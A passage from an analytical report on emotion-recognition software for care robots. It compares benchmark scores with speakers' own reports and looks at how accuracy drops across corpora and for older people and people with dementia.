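On IEMOCAP, it makes little difference whether the software has to match speakers' own ratings or observers' ratings. On MuSE, the same model's predictions of activation agree fairly well with observers' ratings and hardly at all with speakers' own. A developer who tested only on IEMOCAP might therefore miss this gap and conclude that observers' labels are a good substitute for speakers' own. El-Tawil and colleagues think the timing of the self-reports explains much of the contrast, since IEMOCAP's actors rated themselves after watching the video. Watching it made them partly observers of themselves. The MuSE result has a weakness too, because a speaker's single rating for two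 minutes of speech may miss changes that observers heard from one sentence to the next.

Extra training on the IEMOCAP actors' self-ratings didn't help the audio model either. Its agreement with MuSE speakers on valence fell from 0.26 to 0.04, and El-Tawil and colleagues suspect the acting caused the drop. One of their two text models improved slightly, from 0.32 to 0.34.

Their most encouraging result came from having a language model score each transcript from 1 to 5 for how much its content mattered to the speaker. In the MuSE samples with the top score, the same model's estimates of valence agreed with the speakers' ratings at about 0.8, while agreement was near zero at the two lowest scores. Using one model for both tasks is a little worrying, and the researchers checked only a tenth of its scores by hand, for obvious errors. The pattern is plausible, though. A robot might learn much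 more from a resident's account of her husband's death than from her remarks about lunch.

Studies of daily life also suggest that words reveal more about how people feel than tone of voice does. In *Brief speech samples reveal emotional states in daily life* (Koch, Harari and colleagues, 2026), 934 young adults in the United States recorded themselves on their phones describing their situation, thoughts and feelings, and rated how they felt. For people whose recordings were not in the training data, the best models' predictions had a rank correlation of 0.37 with reported contentment and 0.24 with reported sadness. Models using only conventional measures of the voice, such as pitch and loudness, reached 0.15 for contentment and could not usefully predict sadness.

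Koch, Bemmann and colleagues (2026), in *Collecting Prosody in the Wild*, analysed recordings of 560 German adults reading set sentences aloud, so word choice could not reveal the readers' emotions. Voice measures predicted those emotions very weakly, with correlations of 0.12 to 0.13 for activation and 0.02 to 0.03 for valence. The same measures identified a speaker's sex with about 92% accuracy, so the recordings did contain usable information. But reading a sentence about a plate on a table gives people little reason to express emotion, so the result may underestimate how well voice measures work in conversation.

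A robot that spends months with one resident might recognize her emotions better by comparing her voice with her own earlier speech. In *Digital Phenotyping of Voice Biomarkers for Psychological States in College Students*, voice features tracked daily mood, mostly through changes within the same student over time. Speaker-independent accuracy on IEMOCAP does not measure how well a system tracks such changes.

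Datasets that include people's own reports of their emotions are still fairly scarce. A survey, *Datasets for Valence and Arousal Inference* (2025), counted 13 datasets that rely on outside observers and six that combine observers' labels with self-reports. *K-EmoCon, a multimodal sensor dataset for continuous emotion recognition in naturalistic conversations* (2020) also includes labels from the person the speaker was talking to. For care robots, the most relevant new dataset may be *MECO* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2026), which recorded older adults as they watched videos chosen to stir emotions. Those emotions were induced, but the labels come from the participants' own reports.

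### What a benchmark score implies about the speaker

Simple arithmetic shows how little a score against observers reveals about feelings. Suppose a recogniser matches the observers' label on a share *a* of clips, and that label matches the speaker's own on a share *r*. The recogniser's match with the speaker then lies between

a + r − 1 and 1 − |a − r|

(or between zero and the upper limit, if the first expression is negative).

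Suppose the software matches the observers' label on 78% of clips (*a*), which is typical of the best current systems on IEMOCAP, and the observers' label matches the actor's self-rating on 60% (*r*). In 100 clips, the software then disagrees with the observers on 22. In the worst case, the observers were right about the speaker on all 22, so the software is right on only 60 − 22 = 38 clips. In the best case, the observers were wrong on all 22 and the software picks the speaker's own word each time, so it is right on 60 + 22 = 82. The software's accuracy against the self-ratings could therefore be anywhere from 38% to 82%.

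If the software's disagreements with the observers were unrelated to the observers' mistakes, both would be right on about 47 of 100 clips. On about nine more, the observers would be wrong and the software would disagree with them, so it could still happen to choose the speaker's word. The software would therefore match the speaker on between 47% and 56% of clips.

These figures are only illustrative, because *a* and *r* come from different subsets. The 78% covers four emotions in scripted and improvised turns by all ten actors, while the 60% covers a longer list of emotions in improvised turns by six of them. If *r* were 75%, which is closer to what Zhang and colleagues' figures imply, the range would be 53% to 97%. Neither value of *r* comes from data on residents.

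The formula also shows the effect of further progress on the benchmark. If *r* stays at 60%, a recogniser that matched observers 90% of the time (*a* = 90%) would match speakers between 50% and 70% of the time. At *a* = 100%, it would match speakers exactly 60% of the time, because it would repeat all of the observers' mistakes.

### Human carers also rely on what they perceive

A robot maker could reasonably reply that nurses can't observe feelings directly either, and nobody thinks them unfit for the job because they rely on a resident's face, voice and words. *Modeling Self-Reported and Observed Affect from Speech* (Cheng, Bernstein and colleagues, 2018) offers some support for this. Psychiatric patients and other volunteers talked to a phone app and answered questions such as "Are you hopeful?" Ratings from software that analysed only the sound of their voices had an average correlation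 of 0.57 with clinical experts' ratings. But neither the software's ratings nor the experts' correlated highly with the speakers' self-reports, even though those reports were reasonably consistent.

It would therefore be unfair to reject a robot merely because it infers feelings from outward signs. But a nurse on a ward has much more information than the experts had. She may know that a resident slept badly or always says she is fine. Even a looser kind of familiarity seems to help people interpret written text. *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception* (2026) describes research in which readers were generally poor at inferring writers' private states but did better when they belonged to the writer's social group. The nurse can also ask the resident a question and revise her judgment based on the answer.

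IEMOCAP's raters had the preceding conversation as context, but unlike carers, they could not question the actors or draw on years of knowing them. A recogniser that reproduces their labels has learned to predict an onlooker's impression. Such an impression can be a good reason to send someone to check on a resident, as a carer's first impression often is, but that doesn't justify treating it as an established fact about the resident's state of mind.

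### "She sounds upset" and "she is upset"

Observers' labels are direct evidence of expression, such as whether a person sounds upset, at least for speakers and listeners like those in the dataset. They support a claim about feeling, such as that the person is upset, only to the extent that observers are right about what the person feels, which other evidence has to establish.

Suppose a resident is waiting for the result of a scan. She is frightened but hates to be a nuisance, so when the robot asks how she is, she answers brightly, "Oh, I'm fine, dear. You see to the others." Every observer and the recogniser label her "happy", as they did the resident who smiled through her daughter's visit. The label correctly describes how she sounds but not how she feels.

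The labels would not reveal the mistake. Collecting more would probably produce more votes for "happy", and preserving the raters' disagreement would not help because they all agree. If a better recogniser detected a slight strain in her voice and answered "afraid", the benchmark would count that as an error.

Her own report is better evidence in principle, but the one she just gave was untrue. She might tell her daughter the truth that evening, or admit to a nurse she trusts that she is scared. Self-reports can also mislead when nobody is being polite. *Measuring affect dynamics* notes that people recalling an emotional experience give too much weight to its most intense moment and its end. The result can therefore depend on who asks and when. Other residents may look calm without hiding anything, for example because Parkinson's disease has stiffened their faces, and some cannot describe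 their feelings at all.

The wording of the robot's log affects how a nurse responds. If the log reads "sounded cheerful at ten o'clock", a nurse who knows about the scan can see that this describes the resident's voice, and may still stop by. If it reads "mood: good", she may decide that another resident needs her more.

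## What happens when a recogniser meets speech from outside its corpus

To log even "sounded cheerful at ten o'clock", which describes only a voice, the robot has to judge that voice correctly in a resident's room, through its own microphone. Premise 5 is that software works about as well on new recordings as it did on its corpus. The most direct check is a cross-corpus test. Researchers also train and test software entirely on spontaneous speech, which shows how hard such speech is to judge even after plenty of training on it.

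An accuracy of 77% on IEMOCAP's four emotions and a macro-F1 of 0.43 on eight emotions in podcasts are not directly comparable, so the difference between them is not a loss of 34 points. Macro-F1 is a different measure from accuracy, and guessing gives an accuracy of 25% on four equally common emotions but 12.5% on eight.

### An actor, nineteen readers and an annoying computer

Concern about this premise is more than 20 years old. In *How to find trouble in communication* (2002), Batliner, Fischer and colleagues wanted automatic telephone systems to notice when a caller was getting angry, so that a human could take over. They collected three kinds of German speech about making appointments. One actor recorded 1,240 neutral turns and 96 angry ones. Nineteen less experienced speakers each read out 50 neutral and 50 angry sentences. Another 24 people talked to what they believed was a computer,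 but a hidden experimenter chose its replies from a fixed list of misunderstandings and irrelevant remarks. One man patiently explained that he was free from eight when the system first said that an appointment at four in the morning was impossible, but called it a "snore-bag" when it said so again later.

The researchers then had software classify each word from its pitch, loudness and timing, and those of the neighbouring words. The last column averages the two before it.

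| Speech | Neutral words correct | Angry or marked words correct | Unweighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One actor | 95.6% | 91.5% | 93.6% |
| 19 readers | 82.0% | 71.6% | 76.8% |
| 24 users of the simulated system | 75.4% | 70.6% | 73.0% |

Batliner and colleagues' headline figure for the actor is 95.4% of words classified correctly. Because 94% of the actor's words were neutral, a program that always answered "neutral" would have scored almost as high.

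They concluded that the voice becomes a less reliable sign of emotion as the situation becomes more realistic. The table supports this conclusion less than it seems to. Most of the fall comes between the actor and the readers, who were all performing anger on request. The actor was one experienced speaker, while the readers were 19 people with their own habits. The further fall between the readers and people who were really annoyed was only about four points, but the task had changed too. For the recordings of annoyed people, the software had to find words that annotators had marked as unusually stressed, drawn out or over-articulated, whether or not the speaker was angry. All three tests also used speakers whose voices were in the training data.

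In questionnaires, some users said they became really annoyed but didn't try to show it because they thought they were talking to a machine. They often repeated themselves instead. When the researchers added a detector for repeated requests, the software caught more of the turns that signalled trouble. A robot might likewise learn more from a resident's third request to turn the television down than from her tone.

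A few years later, researchers in Germany recorded children giving instructions to Sony's robot dog, Aibo. These recordings, the FAU Aibo corpus, were used as the test for an international challenge in 2009. In *Application of speaker- and language identification state-of-the-art techniques for emotion recognition*, Kockmann, Burget and Černocký (2011) describe their entry, which had the best result in one part of the challenge. Its unweighted accuracy was 41.7% on five classes, where guessing would have given 20%. They contrast such results with accuracies of over 80% on acted speech. The number of classes cannot explain this gap, since the acted Berlin corpus, a standard test at the time, has seven emotions. But the Aibo speakers were children talking to a toy, so the gap does not measure the effect of acting alone.

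### The same model on many corpora

*EmoBox* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2024) held the software constant across 32 emotional speech corpora in 14 languages, testing ten pretrained speech models with the same simple classifier on top of each. The best model overall was Whisper large v3, which was built to transcribe speech. Three of the corpora have many speakers and eight emotions, so guessing would give an unweighted accuracy of 12.5% on each. Whisper reached 75.3% on RAVDESS and 76.4% on MEAD, which are both acted, and 22.2% on MSP-Podcast, which contains clips from real podcasts.

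This is a very large difference on a single scale, but it could have several causes. RAVDESS consists of 24 actors speaking the same two sentences in every emotion, so differences in wording cannot affect recognition. Podcast speakers talk about many subjects and use many kinds of microphone, and some emotions are very rare in their speech. Ma and colleagues also used the models' features without adjusting the models, and other teams have since done much better on podcasts.

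Emotion is not always easier to recognise in acted speech than in everyday speech. The same model got 59.6% on CASIA, an acted Mandarin corpus with six emotions, and 57.8% on EMOVO, an acted Italian corpus with seven, but 82.5% on 400 clips from Urdu talk shows with four emotions. The Urdu test is very small and has fewer classes, but knowing only whether a corpus was acted would not have been enough to predict these scores.

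Ma and colleagues also ran cross-corpus tests among four English corpora. From each corpus they built a test set of 240 clips, 60 for each of four emotions. The table gives Whisper's score for each pair of corpora, with the better direction of training and testing first.

| Pair of corpora | Better direction | Worse direction |
|---|---|---|
| RAVDESS and SAVEE | 66.9% | 49.6% |
| IEMOCAP and MELD | 51.4% | 46.1% |
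| IEMOCAP and SAVEE | 49.3% | 46.1% |
| IEMOCAP and RAVDESS | 48.1% | 38.2% |
| MELD and RAVDESS | 47.0% | 40.7% |
| MELD and SAVEE | 42.2% | 36.4% |

Whisper's unweighted accuracy was 73.5% when it was trained on IEMOCAP and tested on IEMOCAP speakers it had not heard. Its accuracy was well below that on every cross-corpus pair that included IEMOCAP, even though the cross-corpus test was probably easier in one respect, because Ma and colleagues kept only clips on which another emotion recogniser agreed with the original label.

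The paper calls these twelve numbers accuracies, but they average 46.8%, while its chart gives Whisper an average accuracy of 52.0%. Some weaker models have entries as low as 15%, far below the 25% that guessing would give. Macro-F1 can easily fall that low when a model puts almost everything into one class, so the table may contain mislabelled macro-F1 scores. The drop from the within-corpus result is large either way.

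*EmoBox* describes MELD as spontaneous, but MELD's clips come from the sitcom *Friends*. The speakers in all four corpora were therefore performing, and all of them spoke English. A recogniser can lose 20 points or more when it is tested on a different corpus, even if both corpora contain acted English speech.

In *Test Time Adaptation for Speech Emotion Recognition*, Dong, Jia and Dang (2026) trained a recogniser on IEMOCAP's scripted turns and tested it on the improvised ones. It was 51.3% accurate on the usual four emotions, while a recogniser of the same design scored 67.1% when trained on both kinds of turn and tested on a held-out session. The improvised turns are also acted, with the same actors, studio and raters, although Dong and colleagues describe the first test as a move from acted to natural emotion.

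So changing from memorised lines to improvised ones was enough to lower the score by about 16 points. Some of this drop may come from training on only about half as much material, or from a different mix of emotions in the two halves. The drop is still striking because improvised turns are normally easier to classify.

### Podcasts and the 2025 challenge

The best recent evidence on spontaneous speech comes from a competition at Interspeech, a speech technology conference. It aimed to move beyond controlled recordings, according to *The Interspeech 2025 Challenge on Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions* (Naini, Goncalves and colleagues, 2025). The organisers used MSP-Podcast, with different speakers for training and testing. According to *MATER* (2025), a paper on one of the entries, the teams received 84,260 training clips from 2,112 speakers and 31,961 development clips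 from 714 speakers. At least five people had rated each clip.

The test set had 3,200 clips, 400 for each of eight emotions: anger, contempt, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise and neutral. The organisers kept its labels secret and scored the entries themselves. This avoids several problems with IEMOCAP, where each team chooses its own test turns from ten familiar actors.

The organisers' baseline system had a macro-F1 of 0.329. The winning system, described in *MEDUSA* (Chatzichristodoulou, Kosmopoulou and colleagues, 2025), combined 14 models of sound and words and reached a macro-F1 of 0.432 and an accuracy of 43.2%. A program that always answered "neutral" would have a macro-F1 of only 0.03 and an accuracy of 12.5% on this test. The winning system had scored 0.472 on clips that the team had set aside for its own checks, so the internal test overestimated its performance by about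 four points, even within a single corpus.

*ABHINAYA* (Dutta, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) came fourth among 166 entries with a score of 0.418. The team finished training one of its five models after the deadline, and the organisers then measured 0.440, slightly above the winner's score. Progress has been fairly quick, as the top score in a similar 2024 challenge was about 0.35 (Feng, Lertpetchpun and colleagues, 2025, *Developing a Top-tier Framework in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge for Categorized Emotion Prediction*).

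The average covers large differences between emotions. On a balanced set of development clips, Dutta and colleagues' system had an F1 of 0.63 for happiness, 0.56 for sadness and 0.51 for anger, but only 0.26 for fear and 0.23 for contempt. Their two models that used only sound scored 0.12 and 0.17 on fear, while a language model that read an automatic transcript, with no training on the task, scored 0.29. The training data had only 1,120 examples of fear, against more than 29,000 of neutral speech, so more recordings of fear might help. For now, a robot using this technology would be unlikely to notice that a resident was frightened if they were talking about something else.

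Two features of the challenge make its result hard to apply to everyday conversation. The test left out every clip on which the raters had failed to agree, as the usual IEMOCAP benchmark does. Feng and colleagues counted 15,932 such clips in the training data, about 19% of the total. A robot would also encounter such moments, so its task would be harder in this respect. But the test also made rare emotions as common as neutral speech, which lowers accuracy compared with an ordinary sample.

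A recogniser's accuracy depends heavily on the mix of emotions in the test clips. Feng and colleagues' three-model system reached 57.0% accuracy on the development clips, where neutral and happy speech predominate, but its macro-F1, which weights every class equally, was 0.431. A hypothetical recogniser that is right on 70% of neutral clips and 35% of clips in each of seven other classes would be about 39% accurate if all eight classes were equally common, and 63% accurate if 80% of the clips were neutral. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise the higher figure, although the software is no better at recognising sadness or fear in the second case.

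An accuracy of 43% is still more than three times the rate for guessing, and people would miss many of these labels too, because listeners often disagree about mild speech. To find out how much of the shortfall is due to the software, researchers would need to have another person label the same 3,200 clips and score that person the same way.

### Tired champions

Software trained on spontaneous speech may not work on spontaneous speech of another kind. Kakouros, Kang and Chen (2026, *iMiGUE-Speech*) ran a voice classifier of the sort built for the 2024 podcast challenge on recordings of press conferences that 72 players from 28 countries gave after Grand Slam tennis matches. They noted the label it assigned most often in each session.

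| Most frequent label | After a defeat | After a win |
|---|---|---|
| Sad | 85.2% | 64.7% |
| Happy | 5.9% | 15.5% |
| Neutral | 6.9% | 19.0% |
| Fear | 2.0% | 0.8% |

Kakouros and colleagues point out that the classifier labelled losers' sessions "sad" more often than winners', as expected. But it also labelled nearly two thirds of the winners' sessions "sad". If wins and defeats were equally common in the recordings, only about 57% of the "sad" labels would have come from defeats.

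By contrast, a separate program that read the transcripts rated 95.4% of the winners' sessions and 87.1% of the losers' sessions as positive overall. At least 72% of the losers' sessions must therefore have combined a "sad" voice with positive words. Nobody asked the players how they felt or had listeners label the clips, so the study cannot show which program was right in a particular case. Some winners may have been unhappy, but a more likely explanation is that players speak quietly and evenly after hours of tennis, and the classifier had learned to associate such voices with sadness. Residents who are tired or naturally soft-spoken could cause the same error every day.

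Language models that take audio input might avoid this problem by taking more of the situation into account, but there is little evidence so far. In *Acoustic and Semantic Modeling of Emotion in Spoken Language*, Dutta (2026) gives an example in which six raters all heard fear in a voice, while Google's Gemini 3 labelled it "happy" and gave a mistaken explanation. This single clip was chosen to illustrate a weakness, so it doesn't show how often the model is wrong.

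In the challenge, Dutta and colleagues tested SALMONN, an older model of this type, on the podcast development clips. Its macro-F1 was 0.186 without any training for the task and 0.377 after training on podcasts. Newer models may well score higher without such training, but Audio Flamingo 3's high score on IEMOCAP cannot replace a test on spontaneous speech.

### Cameras have the same problem

Commercial face-reading software has shown a similar pattern. *A performance comparison of eight commercially available automatic classifiers for facial affect recognition* (Dupré, Krumhuber and colleagues, 2020) tested eight products on 937 videos of posed and spontaneous expressions of six emotions. Overall accuracy ranged from 48% to 62%, below that of human observers. The two best products came close to human accuracy on posed faces, but accuracy was consistently lower on spontaneous ones.

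The posed and spontaneous videos came from different databases, so the people, the cameras and the method of labelling changed along with the posing. Krumhuber's other work showed that people also find posed faces easier to read, which suggests that some of the drop occurs because spontaneous faces reveal less. The products are now old, so their scores don't show what a 2026 robot can do. The experiment is still a good reason to ask a robot maker for separate results on posed and spontaneous faces, since a combined figure can hide the difference.

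### What causes the drop

It is tempting to attribute all these losses to acting. The table lists what each of the main speech comparisons changed.

| Comparison | What stayed the same | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| One actor, then 19 readers | language, topic, anger on request | number and experience of speakers |
| Readers, then users of a simulated system | language, topic | acting, choice of words, what the software had to find |
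| Scripted, then improvised IEMOCAP | acting, studio, raters, emotions | choice of words, amount of training data |
| RAVDESS, then SAVEE | acting, language, clean sound, emotions | speakers, accent, studio |
| RAVDESS, then MSP-Podcast | language, number of emotions, model | acting, words, speakers, microphones, balance of emotions, raters |

None of these comparisons changes only whether the speech is acted. Jürgens and colleagues came closest by having actors re-enact German radio clips word for word. Researchers could train a recogniser on the re-enactments and test it on the originals, then do the reverse. However, 80 short clips would be very few for training modern software, and the speakers and microphones also differed between the two versions.

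The comparisons do establish that other changes can cause large losses in accuracy by themselves. Recording conditions are the easiest to isolate, because researchers can add noise to clips they have already tested. *Modeling speech emotion with label variance and analyzing performance across speakers* (2025) tests the same podcast clips with moderate and strong noise. A care robot's maker could do the same with recordings of a dining room or a ventilator, at very little cost.

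The number of emotions in a test, and how evenly the recordings are divided among them, affect a recogniser's score even when the software and recordings stay the same. Researchers can remove both effects by reporting results for each emotion and merging categories so that both tests use the same ones. Few published comparisons of acted and spontaneous speech do this, so readers often cannot tell how much of a drop in score comes from these effects rather than from the change in speech.

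The English tests above also leave out differences in language, which matter here because most of the robots described at the start work in China. An IEMOCAP score comes from American actors speaking English, while a recogniser in Hefei has to work for older people speaking Mandarin or a local dialect. Within-corpus scores in *EmoBox* show that software can learn to recognise emotion in many languages when it trains on them, but they do not show that training on English is enough.

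Differences between raters are a less obvious cause of lower accuracy. Two groups of people may label the same voice differently, so a recogniser trained on one group's labels will score lower against the other's, even if it analyses the sound correctly. Tavernor and Mower Provost (2025), in *More Similar than Dissimilar*, found evidence of this. They trained a model on podcasts to predict how each of 1,998 raters would score a clip for valence and activation, with a separate output for each rater. For a new corpus, they compared some of each new rater's scores with all these outputs and picked the closest match.

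Choosing raters with similar judgment worked significantly better than the other methods tested for predicting individual raters' labels without retraining the model. The result held on IEMOCAP, another acted corpus and the unacted monologues of MuSE. The recordings and most of the model were the same in each comparison, so the improvement must have come from the choice of raters. Part of the apparent failure to recognise emotion in a new corpus is disagreement about how to label it.

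### Whether bigger models and adaptation solve it

In *EmoBox*, better pretraining raised accuracy across corpora and within IEMOCAP by broadly similar amounts, so most of the gap between them remained. By the paper's own averages, cross-corpus accuracy rose from 33.4% with the weakest model, wav2vec 2.0 base, to 52.0% with Whisper. A robot maker could cite this gain as evidence that these problems are temporary, since pretrained models are trained on speech from a huge variety of people and rooms, and each generation handles new recordings better. But unweighted accuracy within IEMOCAP also rose between the same two models, from 58.3% to 73.5%.

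Training on large collections of spontaneous speech is more promising. El-Tawil and colleagues tested a model that was trained on thousands of podcast speakers and outputs ratings on scales. It agreed moderately well with observers' ratings on both IEMOCAP and MuSE. These results are probably the best evidence for premise 5, but they offer little support for software that was trained on ten actors and outputs one of four emotion words.

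The other hope is adaptation, in which the software adjusts itself to its new surroundings. In test-time adaptation, it does this with unlabelled speech alone, which would suit a care home where nobody has time to label recordings. Dong and colleagues compared 11 methods. Several of them adjust the model to reduce the entropy of its answers, a measure of how undecided it is:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to emotion i. In the earlier example, the model gave 67% to sadness, 24% to neutral and 9% to anger, so its entropy was about 0.83 (using natural logarithms). If adaptation pushed these to 90%, 7% and 3%, entropy would fall to about 0.39. The model would become more confident in sadness, though adaptation gave it no information about whether the speaker was sad. If the speaker were a resident who was tired and in pain, the model would be more confident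 in the wrong label. Dong and colleagues similarly criticise such methods for assuming one clear emotion when speech is often ambiguous.

When their model went from scripted to improvised IEMOCAP turns, the six entropy methods averaged 49.7%, slightly worse than the 51.3% it scored with no adaptation. The best of all 11 methods reached 51.5%.

Adaptation helped more between IEMOCAP and RAVDESS, but only in one direction. A method called T3A takes the new clips the model classifies most confidently and averages their features to make a new template for each emotion. It then assigns every clip to the template it fits best. This raised accuracy from 37.8% to 43.8% in the direction where the unadapted model had done worst, and from 50.0% to 50.2% in the other.

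LAME, the method that had come first on the improvised turns, was the worst choice here. It favours giving the same label to clips with similar features, and it cut accuracy from 37.8% to 28.7%. So adaptation can make a recogniser considerably worse, and a maker with only unlabelled speech has no way to notice.

A small number of labels is more useful. Tavernor and Mower Provost tried between 5 and 30 labels from each new rater and found that a small set worked about as well as all the available ratings. A nurse could label 30 clips during a short break. This would help the software predict how that nurse would rate a voice, but the nurse could still be wrong about what the resident feels. Tavernor and Mower Provost also treat full retraining on labelled recordings from the new setting as the upper limit for their method.

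SALMONN's improvement from 0.186 to 0.377 likewise came from labelled podcasts. The equivalent for a care robot would be labelled recordings from care homes, and a maker that had them could set some aside to test the robot directly.

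## How people in care differ from the actors in the corpora

IEMOCAP recorded ten actors in a studio, and almost everything that can affect a recording is different with residents in a care-home lounge. Premise 6 is that emotion-recognition software works for residents anyway. Researchers have tested parts of this premise on healthy older people and on people with dementia or Parkinson's disease. A recurring error in their results is that the software tends to label old faces and impaired voices as sad.

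### The room and the listener

| What can change the signal | IEMOCAP | A care home |
|---|---|---|
| Age | actors and drama students | mostly very old people |
| Health | fit enough to rehearse and perform plays | dementia, stroke, Parkinson's disease, hearing loss, medication |
| Language and culture | English, California | the local language or dialect |
| Microphone | directional, pointed at the speaker | inside the robot, wherever it happens to stand |
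| Background | quiet studio | television, alarms, trolleys |
| Other voices | one scene partner | residents, staff and visitors |
| Listener | another actor | a machine |

Distance alone can bury a voice. In the open, the level of a sound falls by

20 × log₁₀(d₂ / d₁) decibels

as the distance from its source grows from d₁ to d₂. Suppose a resident's voice reaches the robot at 62 decibels from half a metre away, while a television adds a steady 55. At three metres, the voice has dropped by 15.6 decibels to about 46 and is quieter than the television. Indoors the real drop is smaller because walls reflect some of the sound, but the reflections also blur the speech.

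Sad people often speak quietly, so software that relies on loudness could also mistake a resident across the room for a subdued one, unless its developers correct for distance. If the robot can't tell who is speaking, it could also attribute the emotions of a character on television to a resident. A recogniser trained on actors may even make its most confident predictions about voices in television dramas, because those speakers are actors too.

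People also tend to show weaker emotions to artificial agents than to other people, as *Exploring Emotion Expression Recognition in Older Adults Interacting with a Virtual Coach* (Palmero, deVelasco and colleagues, 2023) notes. Similarly, some of the annoyed users of the simulated appointment system hid their irritation because they thought they were talking to a computer.

Some people seem to show more happiness to a robot than to a person. In *Perception of Social Robots as Communication Partners in Healthcare for Older Adults* (2026), 35 participants talked to a robot and to a person, and software labelled their facial expressions. It labelled one participant "happy" 98% of the time with the robot. With the person, about 30% of that participant's labels were "neutral" or "surprised". The participant may have been delighted, polite or amused by the situation, and we can't tell which from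 the labels. The researchers also lost four recordings, partly because participants weren't facing the camera. Care residents in armchairs often won't face it either.

### Older voices

The 2019 dataset ElderReact contains 1,323 short videos of 46 older people reacting to things they were shown, according to the systematic review *Deep Learning-Based Facial Expression Recognition for the Elderly* (2025). Palmero and colleagues cite ElderReact as evidence that models trained on other age groups do worse on older adults. They also warn that its speakers may have exaggerated their reactions because of the type of video.

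In *The INTERSPEECH 2020 Computational Paralinguistics Challenge*, Schuller, Batliner and colleagues (2020) asked teams to classify older people's speech as low, medium or high in valence and in arousal. The recordings were personal stories, and the organisers' own systems analysed the words as well as the sound. *Applying Speech Tempo-Derived Features, BoAW and Fisher Vectors to Detect Elderly Emotion* (2020) describes an entry that also used the tempo of speech. Tempo can mislead when used with care residents, because illness can slow a person's speech without lowering their mood.

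The recordings that Palmero and colleagues analysed are closer to what a companion robot would hear. They come from EMPATHIC, a European project to build a virtual coach for healthy older people. The team recruited 157 people, aged about 65 or over, in Spain, France and Norway. Each had two conversations of 5 to 10 minutes with an on-screen coach, one of them about eating habits. The participants believed the coach was automatic, but a hidden operator controlled it. Native speakers marked how each person sounded in the recordings.

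| How the person sounded | Three-second segments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Calm, tired or bored | 72,194 | 95.4% |
| Pleased or amused | 1,752 | 2.3% |
| Puzzled | 1,519 | 2.0% |
| Sad | 152 | 0.2% |
| Tense | 92 | 0.1% |

The volunteers were cheerful and talking about food, so little sadness was to be expected. Still, the three countries together produced almost no examples of the states a care robot is supposed to detect, and all but one of the sad segments came from Spain. In the largest category, the team merged calm with tired and bored because annotators kept confusing them, but for a resident whose mood is sinking, the difference between calm and tired may be what matters.

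Palmero and colleagues dropped the labels for sadness and tension and trained software on the other three. Using only the voice, it had an unweighted accuracy of 66.6% on people who were not in the training data. Adding the face raised this to 68.3%.

That is about twice the rate for guessing, but the software would still make a poor alarm. From the voice alone, it recognised 76% of the calm segments and labelled the rest pleased or puzzled. Even if it caught every segment that really was pleased or puzzled, these false alarms would outnumber them by about five to one, because calm segments were so common.

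Other annotators labelled the participants' faces with the sound off, and the two sets of labels often differ. When participants sounded pleased, their faces looked mostly happy in only about a fifth of the segments in Spain and about two fifths in France. A recogniser that does well against one kind of label may therefore do worse against the other.

The labels also differed by country, with annotators hearing slight excitement in about 30% of the French segments but only 3–4% of the Spanish and Norwegian ones. Because each country had its own annotators, it is unclear whether the French participants were livelier or the French annotators had a lower threshold for excitement. Adding recordings from the other countries to the training data improved results on Spanish and Norwegian voices but cut accuracy on French voices by up to 4.1 points.

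EMPATHIC's participants also had good sight and hearing, spoke fluently and lived independently. Its results are evidence about healthy older people, but most care home residents are there because they are no longer healthy enough to live independently.

### Older faces

*Faces or Models?* (Wang, 2026) tested five freely available facial emotion recognisers on 2,052 studio photographs of 171 adults posing a neutral face and five emotions. Every recogniser did worse on people aged 69–80 than on people aged 19–31, by 11.7 to 15.2 percentage points.

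Human raters had also found the older faces harder, with accuracy falling from 85% to 76%, and older raters did no better. So the faces themselves explain part of the gap, but software lost far more accuracy than people did on some expressions. The table gives the change in accuracy from young to older faces, in percentage points. The recognisers were trained on AffectNet and RAF-DB, two collections of internet photographs.

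| Expression | Trained on AffectNet | Trained on RAF-DB | Human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | −60.7 | −9.7 | −11.3 |
| Fear | 0.0 | −37.3 | −1.9 |
| Disgust | −1.3 | −30.5 | −13.1 |
| Anger | +2.2 | −18.7 | −11.4 |
| Sadness | −10.5 | −1.3 | −12.8 |
| Happiness | 0.0 | −0.3 | −1.1 |

The two AffectNet recognisers had the best overall accuracy on older faces, at about 78%, but they labelled 62% of neutral older faces sad or angry. A resident's face is at rest for much of the day, so a robot with this fault could report distress in someone who is calm. The RAF-DB recognisers missed fear, disgust and anger much more often in older faces than in young ones. Their confidence also differed from their actual accuracy by an average of 18 to 33 points on older faces, compared with 10 to 20 on young ones, so having a robot report emotions only when it is confident would help less with older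 users.

The cause of the age gap is not yet clear, since it remained after Wang adjusted for lighting and for how strongly people posed. But a small amount of retraining may fix it. Wang retrained only the last layer of each network, which turns features into labels, on photographs of 36 older people. Accuracy on other older people was then 6 to 14 points higher than when the same layer was trained on 36 young people, and the age gap nearly vanished. The features evidently already contained the necessary information about older faces, but the original last layer did not turn it into labels correctly.

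This repair relied on posed photographs from the same studio as the test, each with a known expression, which a care home can't supply as easily. The oldest person photographed was 80, younger than many residents. Framing sometimes mattered more than age. When Wang left a margin around each face, the RAF-DB recognisers lost 26 to 44 points on young faces, and two of them stopped recognising happiness altogether. A robot has to crop faces from its own pictures, taken from whatever angle it has.

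### Dementia

Many face recognisers first locate landmarks, such as the corners of the mouth and the edges of the eyelids, and measure expression from their positions. Taati and colleagues found that locating landmarks works less well on people with dementia. A later study, *Limitations and Biases in Facial Landmark Detection* (Asgarian, Zhao and colleagues, including Taati, 2019), tested seven landmark detectors on photographs of 86 older people, of whom 42 had dementia and lived in long-term care and 44 were cognitively healthy. The photographs showed them lying down or being examined by a physiotherapist for painful areas.

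All seven detectors did worse on the people with dementia. The share of front-view photographs in which the landmarks were close enough to the correct positions was 8 to 22 percentage points lower, depending on the detector. For one widely used detector, the share was 61.9%, down from 81.5%. Retraining with photographs from the same group of patients improved results for everyone but left a large gap.

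These detectors are old, and newer ones may do better. The study also measured only landmarks, so it doesn't show how many emotions a recogniser would get wrong. But errors in landmark detection carry over to later steps, and the gap was larger around the mouth, eyes and nose than along the jaw and brows. The patients in long-term care were probably frailer than the healthy group in other ways too, so dementia may not explain the whole difference. That hardly matters for a care robot, since its users will often be frail as well.

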